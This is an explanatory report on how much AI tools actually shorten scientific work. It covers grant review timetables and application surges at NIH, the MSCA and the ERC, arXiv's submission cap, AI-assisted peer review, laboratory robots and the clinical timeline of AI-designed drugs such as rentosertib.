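| Application due | Panel review | Advisory council | Earliest start |
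|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | June–July | August or October | September or December |
| 5 June | October–November | January | April |
| 5 October | February–March | May | July |

Applicants to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, typically wait 8 to 20 months from the deadline to the award, even if they succeed on the first try, according to NIAID's *Understand Standard Due Dates & Review Cycles*. Researchers who apply on 5 June can't start before April, ten months later, and many wait longer.

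Some of that wait comes from the council's timetable. NIAID's *Timeline for Assignment, Review, and Council* puts the full council meeting about 7 months after the deadline, though a few members consider some applications after about 5. NIAID can't award a grant without the council's recommendation, but *Second-Level Review* calls this "a small step" for an application with a good enough score. Having those few members consider more applications early could therefore save up to two months without any new tool. According to *Timelines for Assignment, Review, & Funding*, NIAID funds applications in order of score after the council meets, and some applicants wait until near the end of the fiscal year.

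Faster writing can shorten only the work before the deadline, not these months. *Timelines & Due Dates*, a 2017 guide for applicants, puts that work at several months. A researcher who starts a four-month application on 1 March, for example, misses the June deadline, submits on 5 October, and can start the project the following July. If a tool cuts the four months to two, the researcher makes the June deadline and can start the project in April, three months sooner. A researcher who starts the application on 1 February makes the June deadline with or without the tool, so the project starts no sooner.

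Faster writing may help more with resubmissions, which NIAID tells applicants to expect. An applicant rejected in the June round gets the reviewers' comments at best about three weeks before the next resubmission deadline, 5 November. If the revision takes two months, the applicant has to wait for the 5 March deadline, and the project can start in September or December. Revising within three weeks would allow a start in July. Three weeks is only enough when the reviewers want a better explanation, because few laboratories can run a new experiment in that time.

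### Six applications a year

Some researchers used the time they saved to apply more often. NIH (2025) announced that it would limit each principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, to six applications a year, including renewals and resubmissions. The limit applied from the deadline of 25 September 2025. NIH had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round, and thought this could "unfairly strain" its review process. It also stopped treating applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's own ideas.

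NIH says the cap affects relatively few investigators. It stops the extreme cases but still allows a much larger increase in applications. If 10,000 investigators each went from one application a year to two, reviewers would have 10,000 more to read, and the cap wouldn't block any of them.

AI may also change which applications succeed. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, used confidential submissions from two large US universities to estimate how much of each proposal's abstract a language model had modified. Among proposals by the same investigator, those with high AI involvement were about 4 percentage points more likely to win NIH funding than those with low involvement, but there was no clear difference at the National Science Foundation. These are correlations, and investigators may have used AI more on proposals that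 were stronger anyway. Even if AI caused the difference, applicants competing for a fixed budget couldn't all gain this advantage over each other.

Proposals with more AI involvement were also more similar to what the agency had funded the year before. To check whether this similarity came only from wording, Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewriting barely changed how distinctive the abstracts were on their measure, so the ideas had probably become more alike.

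### More applicants for the same money

The European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (MSCA) pay for postdoctoral researchers to work abroad. Their 2025 fellowship call drew 17,066 proposals, up 64.6 percent from 10,360 the year before, according to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025). The call closed on 10 September, and the Commission planned to announce the results in mid-February. The surge did not delay the decision, which the Commission announced on 9 February, according to its *MSCA awards €404.3 million to postdoctoral researchers* (2026).

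The success rate for an EU research fellowship fell from 16.4 to 9.6 percent, with 1,610 projects funded, according to Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*. Some proposals that scored 97 out of 100 were not funded. If an applicant's chances are independent from year to year, the probability of winning at least once in three annual calls falls from 42 to 26 percent. The average researcher may therefore wait longer for a fellowship even though each decision arrives on time.

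Competition can also use up most of the time that AI saves. Suppose a proposal took four weeks to write in 2024 and two weeks in 2025. Applicants would have spent about 24 weeks writing for every fellowship awarded in 2024 and 21 weeks in 2025. Halving the work on each proposal would have cut the writing time per fellowship by only 13 percent, while reviewers had 65 percent more proposals to assess.

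At the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists and their teams, the extra proposals go to panels that each meet twice a year for a week. Its president, Leptin, wrote in *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding* (2026) that panels used to handle between 50 and 150 proposals and that some now have more than 250. If a meeting allows 40 hours of discussion, 100 proposals get 24 minutes each, and 250 get less than 10. The ERC had already enlarged its panels and simplified the procedure, so Leptin announced that many unsuccessful applicants would have to wait a year longer before reapplying.

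More than 1,000 scientists objected to the European Research Council's (ERC) new rules. According to Science|Business' *European Research Council reversal follows a backlash against new measures*, they mainly wanted a two-step process with a shorter first proposal. The ERC softened some of the rules within two weeks (ERC, 2026). A ban on reapplying keeps the panels on schedule by making applicants wait. An extra year's exclusion delays a project by far more time than faster writing can save.

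### How much of the surge comes from AI

Leptin's letter does not mention AI, but others blame AI for much of the growth. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) collected figures from 12 funders in six countries. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications rose by 17 percent between 2022 and 2024 and by 57 percent between 2022 and 2025. James Wilsdon, the institute's director, thinks AI is likely to be behind a significant part of this because the increases began soon after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. But he and Geraint Rees of University College London wrote in *Nature* that it was "not yet possible to pinpoint" the link, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026).

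About 70 percent of the growth came in 2025, when researchers had better models, but the timing is weak evidence because other things had changed too. The Commission attributes the MSCA surge to applicants from outside the EU, who made up about half the total. Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* links their interest to American science cuts and an EU campaign to attract researchers. Applicants from outside the EU could explain the whole increase only if they had made up just 18 percent or so of applicants in 2024.

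Both explanations can apply to the same researcher, who may apply from Asia because Europe has become more attractive and be able to do so because a language model helps with the English. *LLM-assisted proposal writing in competitive R&D funding* (2026) examined companies' applications to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. By the end of 2024, about 40 percent of abstracts contained text modified by a language model, and this was more common in countries with lower English proficiency. A comparison of repeated submissions of the same proposal showed no clear effect of AI-assisted writing on scores.

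Many of these companies would have applied without AI, so the 40 percent is not the share of applications that AI caused. If easier writing alone were enough to cause a surge, applications should have surged at every funder. But applications for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships rose by just 14 percent between 2022 and 2025, compared with 142 percent for the MSCA. AI has probably added to the surge, but the evidence is not enough to estimate its share.

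### More papers, and a weaker sign of quality

Researchers have better estimates for scientific papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post online without waiting for a journal's decision. They trained a program to recognise AI-assisted abstracts and counted an author as an adopter from their first flagged abstract. They compared adopters' output with that of similar non-adopters.

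| Preprint server | Main fields | Increase in papers after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 36.2% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 52.9% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 59.8% |

Authors with Asian names working in Asia gained most, up to 89 percent on bioRxiv, which fits the idea that the tools mainly saved time on writing in English. The data end in June 2024, so the estimates may be too low for current models. They may also be too high for the models of the time, because someone who posts many papers in a year has more chances of being flagged that year, and a productive year may then be mistaken for an effect of AI.

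Kusumegi and colleagues counted papers but did not measure how long the research took, and a rise in papers does not show that projects finish sooner. Researchers may have written up old results that they would otherwise have left unpublished, or divided one project into more papers.

They also found that AI had made complex language, which reviewers use to judge papers quickly, a less reliable sign of quality. More complex language went with a higher chance of appearing in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Some preprints were only months old when the data ended, so a paper counted as unpublished might still have been under review. But the same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference, where this problem does not arise.

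Editors who can no longer take careful prose as a sign of careful work must spend longer on each paper or find another shortcut. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would reduce the benefit to researchers who are not native English speakers.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies AI as a research method instead of a writing aid. Among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences since 1980, it identifies about 311,000 that used AI, mostly older kinds of machine learning. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not. The study compares different people, and Hao and colleagues accept that they can't fully establish cause. Successful scientists with large datasets may be more likely to use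 AI.

Researchers measured the range of topics by placing papers in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. A batch of AI papers covered a range 4.63 percent narrower than a batch of other papers. AI research clustered where data are plentiful. Papers that built on the same AI study cited one another 22 percent less, and some were so similar that their authors had probably duplicated work without knowing it.

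Despite the narrower range, science as a whole may cover more topics than before if scientists who use AI write three times as many papers. But the average extra paper adds less than earlier papers did, which is another case of the stepping-on-toes effect.

### A monthly limit at arXiv

The growth in papers has strained even arXiv, where volunteer moderators check submissions before they go online, without full peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month in all fields.

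Boboris explained that a practical limit on how fast anyone could write independent papers used to mean that moderators only had to restrain the few people well above it. She called the new cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect from authors who use AI. According to 闻乐 (2026), arXiv also complained of thin papers and "salami papers", in which authors split a single study into several papers. A rejected submission still counts toward the limit because moderators have spent time on it.

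arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4 percent more than in September, compared with average growth of 2.8 percent a month over the previous two years, so there was no sign of a slowdown. One month can't show what would have happened without the cap, but there are reasons to expect a small effect. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns. Like NIH's limit, it also does nothing about large numbers of people who each write one more paper.

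Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the amount of science entering the record to the time its volunteers can spare. She argues that researchers with AI agents and automated laboratories can now get from one question to the next in days. A monthly limit could delay them. But removing the cap would not give the moderators more time, so the papers might wait in a queue instead. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, went further and turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), wrote that the pause was meant to ease pressure on moderators and allow time to write a policy.

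### Whether review has become slower

Growth in submissions is not evidence of slower decisions. Twice as many submissions would lengthen the wait if reviewers spent as long on each one, but they may instead spend less time on each, as the ERC's panels had to, or reject more at first sight. Neither Kusumegi and colleagues nor Hao and colleagues measured how long journals took to decide, and arXiv's figures are counts of submissions.

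NIAID's guidance is weak evidence that waits for grants have grown longer. The shortest time it lists from submission to award rose from 5 months in the 2017 guide to 6 months in the 2019 edition of *Timelines & Due Dates*, and is now 8 months. The longest has stayed at 20 months. But these are ranges for planning, not averages of real cases, and the first increase came before ChatGPT was released. The MSCA results are more direct evidence, though from a single call, that a funder can handle a surge in applications without missing its date.

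Journals have no common decision date, so a backlog could lengthen the wait for a decision. The average wait can hide this, because quick rejections lower it. Suppose a journal rejects 40 of every 100 papers after one week and decides on the rest after 20 weeks of review. The average decision takes 12.4 weeks. If more weak papers arrive and the journal rejects 60 of every 100 after one week, while the other 40 now take 26 weeks, the average falls to 11 weeks, although every reviewed paper waits six weeks longer. A fair comparison of the years before and after 2023 would therefore separate immediate rejections from reviewed papers. It would also include papers still waiting, because leaving them out makes recent years look faster.

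### Using AI to review

If AI has made writing less work, it might make reviewing less work too. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest "reviewer agents" that check a paper's methods and claims and assess its novelty. Rees and Wilsdon want funders to rely less on written proposals and use AI to assess applicants' previous work, then draw up a shortlist. They think bans on AI-written applications are impossible to enforce.

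The British funding agency UKRI has projects to test AI in three roles, according to RoRI's *AI in Funding*. AI could desk-reject weak applications before anyone reviews them, act as one of the reviewers, or act as a "meta-reviewer" that draws the other reviews together.

Desk rejection saves much work only if many applications are bad. Among the funders that Rees and Wilsdon studied, the share of applications below the quality threshold fell from 20 percent in 2018 to 5 percent in 2025, so even a perfect filter would now remove only one in twenty. Desk rejection could be more useful to arXiv, where much of the complaint is about thin papers.

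Ranking good applications is harder, and errors there are difficult to notice. RoRI warns that AI shortlists could favour people who have already won grants and harm early-career researchers, less prestigious institutions and new fields. The tendency Qian and colleagues found could make this worse. If applicants use AI to write proposals that resemble last year's winners, and the funder's AI was trained on those winners, both tools will favour proposals like those already funded.

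A trial that only measures how often AI agrees with human reviewers would miss this problem, since the two may share preferences. A better trial would have AI and human panels rank the same applications separately, fund some of the projects they disagree on, and compare the results years later. For papers, a quicker test would be to plant errors and count how many each kind of reviewer finds.

Even a very good AI reviewer would not by itself get an NIH grant awarded sooner, because a June applicant would still have to wait for the January council meeting.

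### Changing the gate itself

Funders can also change the timetable or how they choose applications. According to NIH's *Continuous Submission*, some of the scientists who serve on the agency's panels and councils can already submit several kinds of application at any time and get a timely review. But each application still goes to a scheduled council round. Extending this option to everyone would help most if councils met more often or left routine approvals to a few members.

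A two-step process, as the ERC's critics proposed, reduces reading time. Suppose a full proposal takes an hour to read and a short one takes 15 minutes. Reading 250 full proposals takes 250 hours. Reading 250 short ones and then 75 full ones takes 137.5 hours, and 175 applicants don't have to write a full proposal. But a second deadline could add months to successful applicants' cycles.

In a grant lottery, reviewers remove the applications that are not good enough and the funder draws the winners from the rest. This makes sense when scores near the cut-off are a poor guide to which project is better, which is plausible when proposals with 97 points out of 100 fail. But if the MSCA reviewers had removed only 5 percent of the eligible proposals, each remaining one would have had about a 10 percent chance of winning. Anyone allowed a second entry would have had about a 19 percent chance of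 at least one win, so a lottery needs a strict limit on entries per person when applications are easy to produce. A compromise is to fund the clearly best proposals directly and draw lots among the borderline ones. Neither version shortens the cycle unless the funder holds the draw earlier than the panel would have met.

Fast grants are meant to save time by using short applications and promising a decision within days or weeks. Suppose a project needs 3 months to write the application, 12 months to get the money and 36 months of research. Halving the writing time takes 1.5 months off the total of 51, while a decision within one month takes off 11. The funder has to keep reviewers available throughout the year and accept a less thorough check, so fast grants suit small awards better than large ones. They are also attractive to people who use AI tools to write applications, and a funder that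 promises an answer in two weeks has little time to work through a backlog. To measure how faster review affects the research it funds, the funder could randomly assign eligible applications to fast or ordinary review and compare the resulting research.

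## Laboratory research and its untested hypotheses

Once a project has funding, the researchers have to run the experiments, which in much of science is the slowest step in developing a new idea. AI tools can suggest a hypothesis, plan the test and analyse the results, but a person or a robot still has to carry out the test.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About three quarters said AI saved them time, and the average saving was nearly seven hours a week, most of which went back into research. The table shows some of their other answers.

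| Answer | Share of scientists |
|---|---|
| Uses AI every day | 47% |
| Main bottleneck has moved to a later stage of research in the past two years | 44% |
| Backlog of untested hypotheses has grown | 41% |
| Backlog of untested hypotheses has shrunk | 25% |
| Experiments and data collection are the main constraint | 24% |

The scientists came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. All the figures are the scientists' own estimates, and the programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Fifteen of the 18 researchers behind the survey list Google or Google DeepMind as an employer, and both make AI tools for scientists. That is a reason for caution about the seven hours, but less so about the backlog, which does little to promote those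 tools.

Almost nine in ten of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output. Forty-six percent spend more than a quarter, or over an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saves seven hours a week.

### What a backlog costs

Having more ideas doesn't necessarily slow down the ones a laboratory tests. Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) gives the example of a research group that has ten good ideas a month and can test eight, but with AI has 100 and can test ten. If the group tested ideas in the order they came up, though, it would have over 1,000 waiting after a year, and a new idea would wait nine years.

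A sensible group would test only the most promising ideas, so its gain would depend on how well it chose. If one test in ten used to succeed and better choices raise this to one in five, the group goes from 0.8 successes a month to two, although each experiment takes as long as before. If its choices are no better, the 90 surplus ideas only add sorting work.

The survey can't show which of these is happening. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the survey did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. Safe projects are often quicker to test, so a laboratory could report shorter cycles after adopting AI partly because it had started asking easier questions.

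Laboratory records would be better evidence than a questionnaire. A widely cited 2024 preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) appeared to provide such evidence for a materials laboratory, but it can't count as evidence on either side. MIT announced in May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

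The closest thing to a controlled test comes from outside the laboratory. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers randomly gave 400 social scientists access to Claude Code, which Anthropic sells. After six months, this group had started 14 percent more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to more papers. If they never do, the scientists will have more projects under way but finish them at the same rate, and by Little's law the average project will take longer.

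### From a hypothesis to a cell test

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with the company's own researchers, argues that AI agents have made ideas easy to produce, while tests remain slow and expensive. In one of its examples, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. He picked two candidates based on the literature and his own experience. Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent that generates and ranks hypotheses, picked three.

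All five drugs then had to be tested on live human liver cells. Neither of Peltz's drugs showed a benefit, while two of the agent's three blocked fibrosis and helped the cells regenerate. The agent may have saved Peltz another round of testing after his own candidates failed, but it did not make the cell test faster.

Five drugs are too few to show that the agent chooses better than an expert. If two of the five work, a random choice of three would include both 30 percent of the time. A drug that succeeds in cells still needs human trials.

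The essay's other example suggests a larger time saving. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. Before they published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five possible explanations within two days and ranked the correct one first. According to the essay, the team would have saved years if they had started with that idea.

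How many years the agent could have saved depends on how the team spent the decade. It could have spared them wrong turns on the way to the hypothesis, but they would still have needed the experiments that confirmed it. Penadés could also recognise the right explanation at once because he already knew it. A team with a new problem would have to test the five explanations to find out which was right.

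Google DeepMind wants governments to open existing research facilities to more scientists and to pay for automated ones. Many researchers already struggle to get time at these facilities, so more capacity could shorten the queue.

### How far a biomedical project can shrink

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, tried to estimate the effect on a whole project. They divided biomedical research into nine tasks:

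- reviewing existing knowledge
- generating hypotheses
- designing experiments
- getting ethics approval and permits
- running experiments
- analysing data
- interpreting results
- writing the paper
- publishing it

Only running the experiments counts as physical work, and the other eight count as mental work.

Hebenstreit and colleagues then collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. The figures fell into two groups. From the lower group, they estimated that the tools of early 2025 could make physical and mental work about twice as fast. From the higher group, they took ceilings for future AI of 25 times for physical work and 100 times for mental work. Some of the higher figures come from very narrow tasks. For example, one system wrote a Wikipedia-style article in 8 minutes, compared with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors report. Researchers are also more likely to publish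 a large speed-up than a disappointing one.

Their worked example is a 36-month project, with 24 months of mental work and 12 of physical work. Three of the physical months are spent waiting for biological processes, such as cell growth, which no tool can shorten.

| Speed-up | Mental work | Other physical work | Biological waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 9 months | 3 months | 36 months |
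| 2 times for both | 12 | 4.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 100 times for mental work only | 0.24 | 9 | 3 | 12.2 |
| 100 times for mental, 25 times for physical | 0.24 | 0.36 | 3 | 3.6 |

At first, tools for mental work save the most time, because the project involves more mental than physical work. Doubling the speed of mental work saves 12 months, while doubling the speed of physical work saves 4.5. But once mental work is 100 times faster, it takes up only a week of a project that still lasts a year, and making it 1,000 times faster would save less than another week. Almost any further saving then has to come from the laboratory, where the three months of biological waiting remain. If growing cells or observing animals took nine of the 12 physical months, the total in the last row would be 9.4 months instead of 3.6.

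Blekhman applies Amdahl's law to the same question and sounds much more pessimistic. If reviewing the literature and generating hypotheses take 5 percent of a project, a tool that does them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5 percent. Both calculations are correct, but Hebenstreit and colleagues also count design, analysis, writing, approval and publication as mental work, which brings its share of the project to two thirds.

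This overstates how much AI can speed up approval and publication, because most of the time they take is waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite averages of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval, and a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on a paper in each round. Together these waits come to about seven months. If AI can't shorten seven of the 24 months counted as mental work, the project in the last row takes 10.5 months, and the overall speed-up falls from 10 times to 3.4 times.

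Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers whether the ceilings were plausible for projects they had led. Those projects had taken 72 months on average, including 20 months of running experiments.

| Task | Thought the ceiling too high | Thought it plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Designing experiments | 7 of 7 | 0 |
| Running experiments | 7 of 8 | at most 1 |
| Generating hypotheses | 7 of 8 | at most 1 |
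| Ethics approval | at most 3 of 7 | 4 |
| Writing the paper | at most 4 of 8 | 4 |

One of the eight cited the time needed to take blood from 200 people, and another pointed out that a study of effects three months after a treatment has to last three months. All eight also considered the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools at least a moderate limit, and six rated it major or crucial.

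The sample was only eight people, and they were judging hypothetical tools against projects they had done without them. Better models won't change the facts behind their doubts about running experiments. Their doubts about hypotheses are less secure, because they concern what AI can think of, and in at least one case, that of Penadés, an agent did in two days what had taken experts years.

### More experiments from the same researchers

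A laboratory can also use the time AI saves to run more experiments. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) models how much scientific output could grow on a fixed research budget. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that researchers in laboratory sciences spend about 40 percent of their time on physical work. If AI did everything except the physical work, the model predicts three to four times as much output in these fields, and 15 to 16 times as much in some fields that need no laboratory. With the AI of late 2026, it predicts 1.41 times as much output in chemistry and 1.96 times as much in computing.

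These are predictions about throughput. Suppose ten chemists each spend two days a week at the bench and three at a desk. If AI takes over the desk work, they can spend all five days at the bench and run 2.5 times as many experiments, provided there is enough equipment. Each experiment still takes as long as before. The project gets shorter only if it was waiting for a free chemist, or if the experiments can run side by side.

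### What a laboratory robot speeds up

Automated laboratories are meant to relieve the physical bottleneck. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a mobile robot chemist, reported in 2020, that handled 16 samples at a time and completed 688 experiments in 8 days. A person working by hand would need an estimated half a day per experiment, or 344 days in all, so the robot was 43 times as fast.

Little of that speedup came from doing each experiment faster. The robot ran 43 batches of 16 experiments in 192 hours, or about one batch every 4.5 hours. If half a day means four working hours, the 43-fold speedup breaks down as follows.

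| Robot compared with a person | Gain |
|---|---|
| 16 samples at once instead of one | 16 times |
| 24 hours a day instead of 8 | 3 times |
| 4.5 hours for each batch instead of 4 | 0.9 times |
| All three together | 43 times |

A chemist who uses each result to design the next experiment cares mainly about how many hours a day the robot works and how long each batch takes. The robot can complete a round of design, test and redesign about 2.7 times as often as a person because it works through the night. The other factor of 16 comes from parallel attempts, which don't help when each step depends on the last. That factor is also based on a chemist who prepares one sample at a time, though a chemist could presumably prepare several at once. Hebenstreit and colleagues also object to comparing robots with people who do one experiment after another.

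In one protein-engineering project, an AI system chose which proteins to make, an automated laboratory made and tested them, and the results guided the next choice. The project took six months, including shipping delays, compared with six to twelve months by ordinary methods. The researchers thought better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. If these projections are right, the system spent most of the six months waiting. Having the materials ready on site might have saved months, while a faster robot would have made little difference.

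One commercial cloud laboratory, an automated facility that scientists operate remotely, claims to produce publishable data in 24 hours instead of three months, or about 90 times as fast. It also says its customers publish after one year instead of 1.96 years, only about twice as fast. Both claims can be true if a typical paper needs about four rounds of data and the rest of the work takes as long as before. Both claims are based on the company's own data.

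New facilities often announce how many experiments they can run but not how long each round of design and testing takes. According to Sina, the US National Science Foundation is giving Northwestern University $20 million for a laboratory where AI designs proteins and machines make and test them. The laboratory plans to produce and study more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day. A researcher who wants to improve one protein step by step would also need to know the wait between submitting a design and getting the result, which could be one day or three months at that rate.

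Automated laboratories still can't do most laboratory work. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who builds AI research systems, told Hall that they can mostly do some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. They are also expensive, and Hebenstreit and colleagues report that users find them hard to troubleshoot remotely and too rigid for exploratory research. A group that changes direction every few weeks may take longer to set up the robot than to do the experiment by hand.

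## From drug candidate to approved medicine

A molecule that works in the laboratory is many years from being a medicine. Its developers first test its safety in animals and then run three phases of human trials. Phase I checks safety and dosing in a small group, often healthy volunteers. Phase II tests whether the drug works in patients, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether to approve it for sale.

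The average successful drug takes 10.5 years from Phase I to approval, according to ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024). The trade association BIO's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021) divides the same total into the four periods at the bottom of this table. The dates are for a project that starts in January 2027 and spends three years on discovery and one year on animal studies.

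| Stage | Length | Dates | What mainly sets the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 3 years | 2027 to 2029 | Design and laboratory tests |
| Animal studies | 1 year | 2030 | Biology, since animals receive the drug for months |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | January 2031 to April 2033 | Trial approvals, cautious increases in dose |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | April 2033 to November 2036 | Recruitment, the pace of the disease |
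| Phase III | 3.3 years | November 2036 to March 2040 | Hospital contracts, recruitment, the pace of the disease |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | March 2040 to mid-2041 | The regulator |

Diseases progress at widely different speeds, which affects how long trials take. A recent psoriasis trial could compare patients' skin after 16 weeks, whereas trials in slow lung diseases often last a year. Setting up a trial also takes time. In the United States, a company must wait 30 days after applying to the FDA before it first gives a new drug to a person, and each hospital that joins a trial needs ethics approval and a contract.

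### Rentosertib

The best-documented AI-designed drug is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico used its software to identify the protein TNIK as a target and then to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company went from target to preclinical candidate, the molecule chosen for final safety tests, in about 18 months. The later dates come from the plan Insilico presented in July 2026, as reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

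| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Insilico identifies the target |
| 2021 | Candidate chosen, first human trial |
| April 2023 | Phase IIa begins in China |
| 2025 | Phase IIa results published |
| September 2026 | First Phase III patient due |
| November 2028 | Last patient due to enrol |
| December 2029 | First results |
| March 2030 | Application to the regulator |
| September 2030 | Approval, if all goes well |

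In late 2026, rentosertib is at the very start of Phase III. Insilico registered the trial only in July 2026, although Proffitt's article dates the first patient to September 2025.

If the plan holds, the whole cycle will take ten years and nine months, almost four years less than the typical project above. Faster discovery accounts for about a year and a half of the difference. The rest would come from later stages, where Insilico has skipped a step and hopes for a quick review. The planned schedule could still slip, while the 10.5-year average already includes delays.

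Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI greatly speeds up the work before a candidate exists, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic". The four years from the first Phase III patient to approval consist of 26 months of recruitment, 12 months of treatment for the last patient, one month to get results, three to prepare the application and six for the review. Insilico expects to need about 50 hospitals for 320 patients, so each will recruit about one patient every four months. If slow contracts cause the hospitals to open evenly over the first year instead of all at once, recruitment will take about six months longer. That would cancel a third of the 18 months saved by halving a three-year discovery stage.

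How much time AI saved in discovery depends on the comparison. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* compares rentosertib's 18 months with a typical 4 to 5 years, a saving of 30 to 42 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) uses 2.5 to 4 years, a saving of 12 to 30 months. Insilico's figure is safer because the company has no reason to understate its advantage. *AI in Drug Discovery* gives 3 to 6 years for conventional projects, but that period runs to Phase I and includes animal studies, so it isn't comparable with 18 months. Rentosertib's timeline was not unusual for the company, whose projects have averaged 12 to 18 months. But that average covers only projects that produced a candidate, and it doesn't measure the candidates' quality.

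There is still little evidence that rentosertib works. In Phase IIa, 71 patients received one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group given the highest daily dose, taken all at once, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. This difference of 119 millilitres could be due to chance, because its margin of error is roughly 130 millilitres in either direction, calculated from the margins that the medical news site AJMC reports for each group. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and its groups of about 18 people were too small to establish whether the drug works.

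A company would normally run a larger Phase IIb trial next to confirm the effect and the dose. Insilico decided to go straight to Phase III in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Skipping Phase IIb probably saves more time than faster chemistry did, but it raises the risk of spending three years on the wrong dose. Admilparant, Bristol Myers Squibb's drug for the same disease, succeeded at 60 milligrams twice daily in a 52-week Phase III trial with about 1,255 adults. The 120-milligram dose in the same trial missed statistical significance (Johnson, 2026, *ALOFT-IPF*).

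### How AI-discovered drugs have fared

*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues, counted 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials by 2026. Sixty had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), though completing a phase does not mean a drug passed it. The median company took 6.5 years from its founding to its first Phase I trial, including time spent building its tools. At least one other AI-designed drug is further along than rentosertib. It is an asthma antibody from Generate:Biomedicines, which began a Phase III trial in December 2025.

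No AI-discovered drug had won approval by July 2026. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, which is under review at the FDA, may soon become the first. Nimbus and Schrödinger designed it largely with physics-based software, and people disagree about whether that makes it an AI drug.

The most quoted success rates come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind them. The industry averages are from BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, which reports an analysis by the data company PitchBook.

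| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Industry average |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 40–65% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 (40%) | 29% |

PitchBook interprets both rows as good news. But other analysts put the historical average for Phase II success at about 40 percent, which would mean AI has made no difference in that phase. Ten trials are too few to settle the question, because even if the true rate for AI drugs were 29 percent, four or more successes in ten would still happen about a third of the time. IQVIA (2026) found that a newer group of AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase II about as often as other drugs, though this group was also small.

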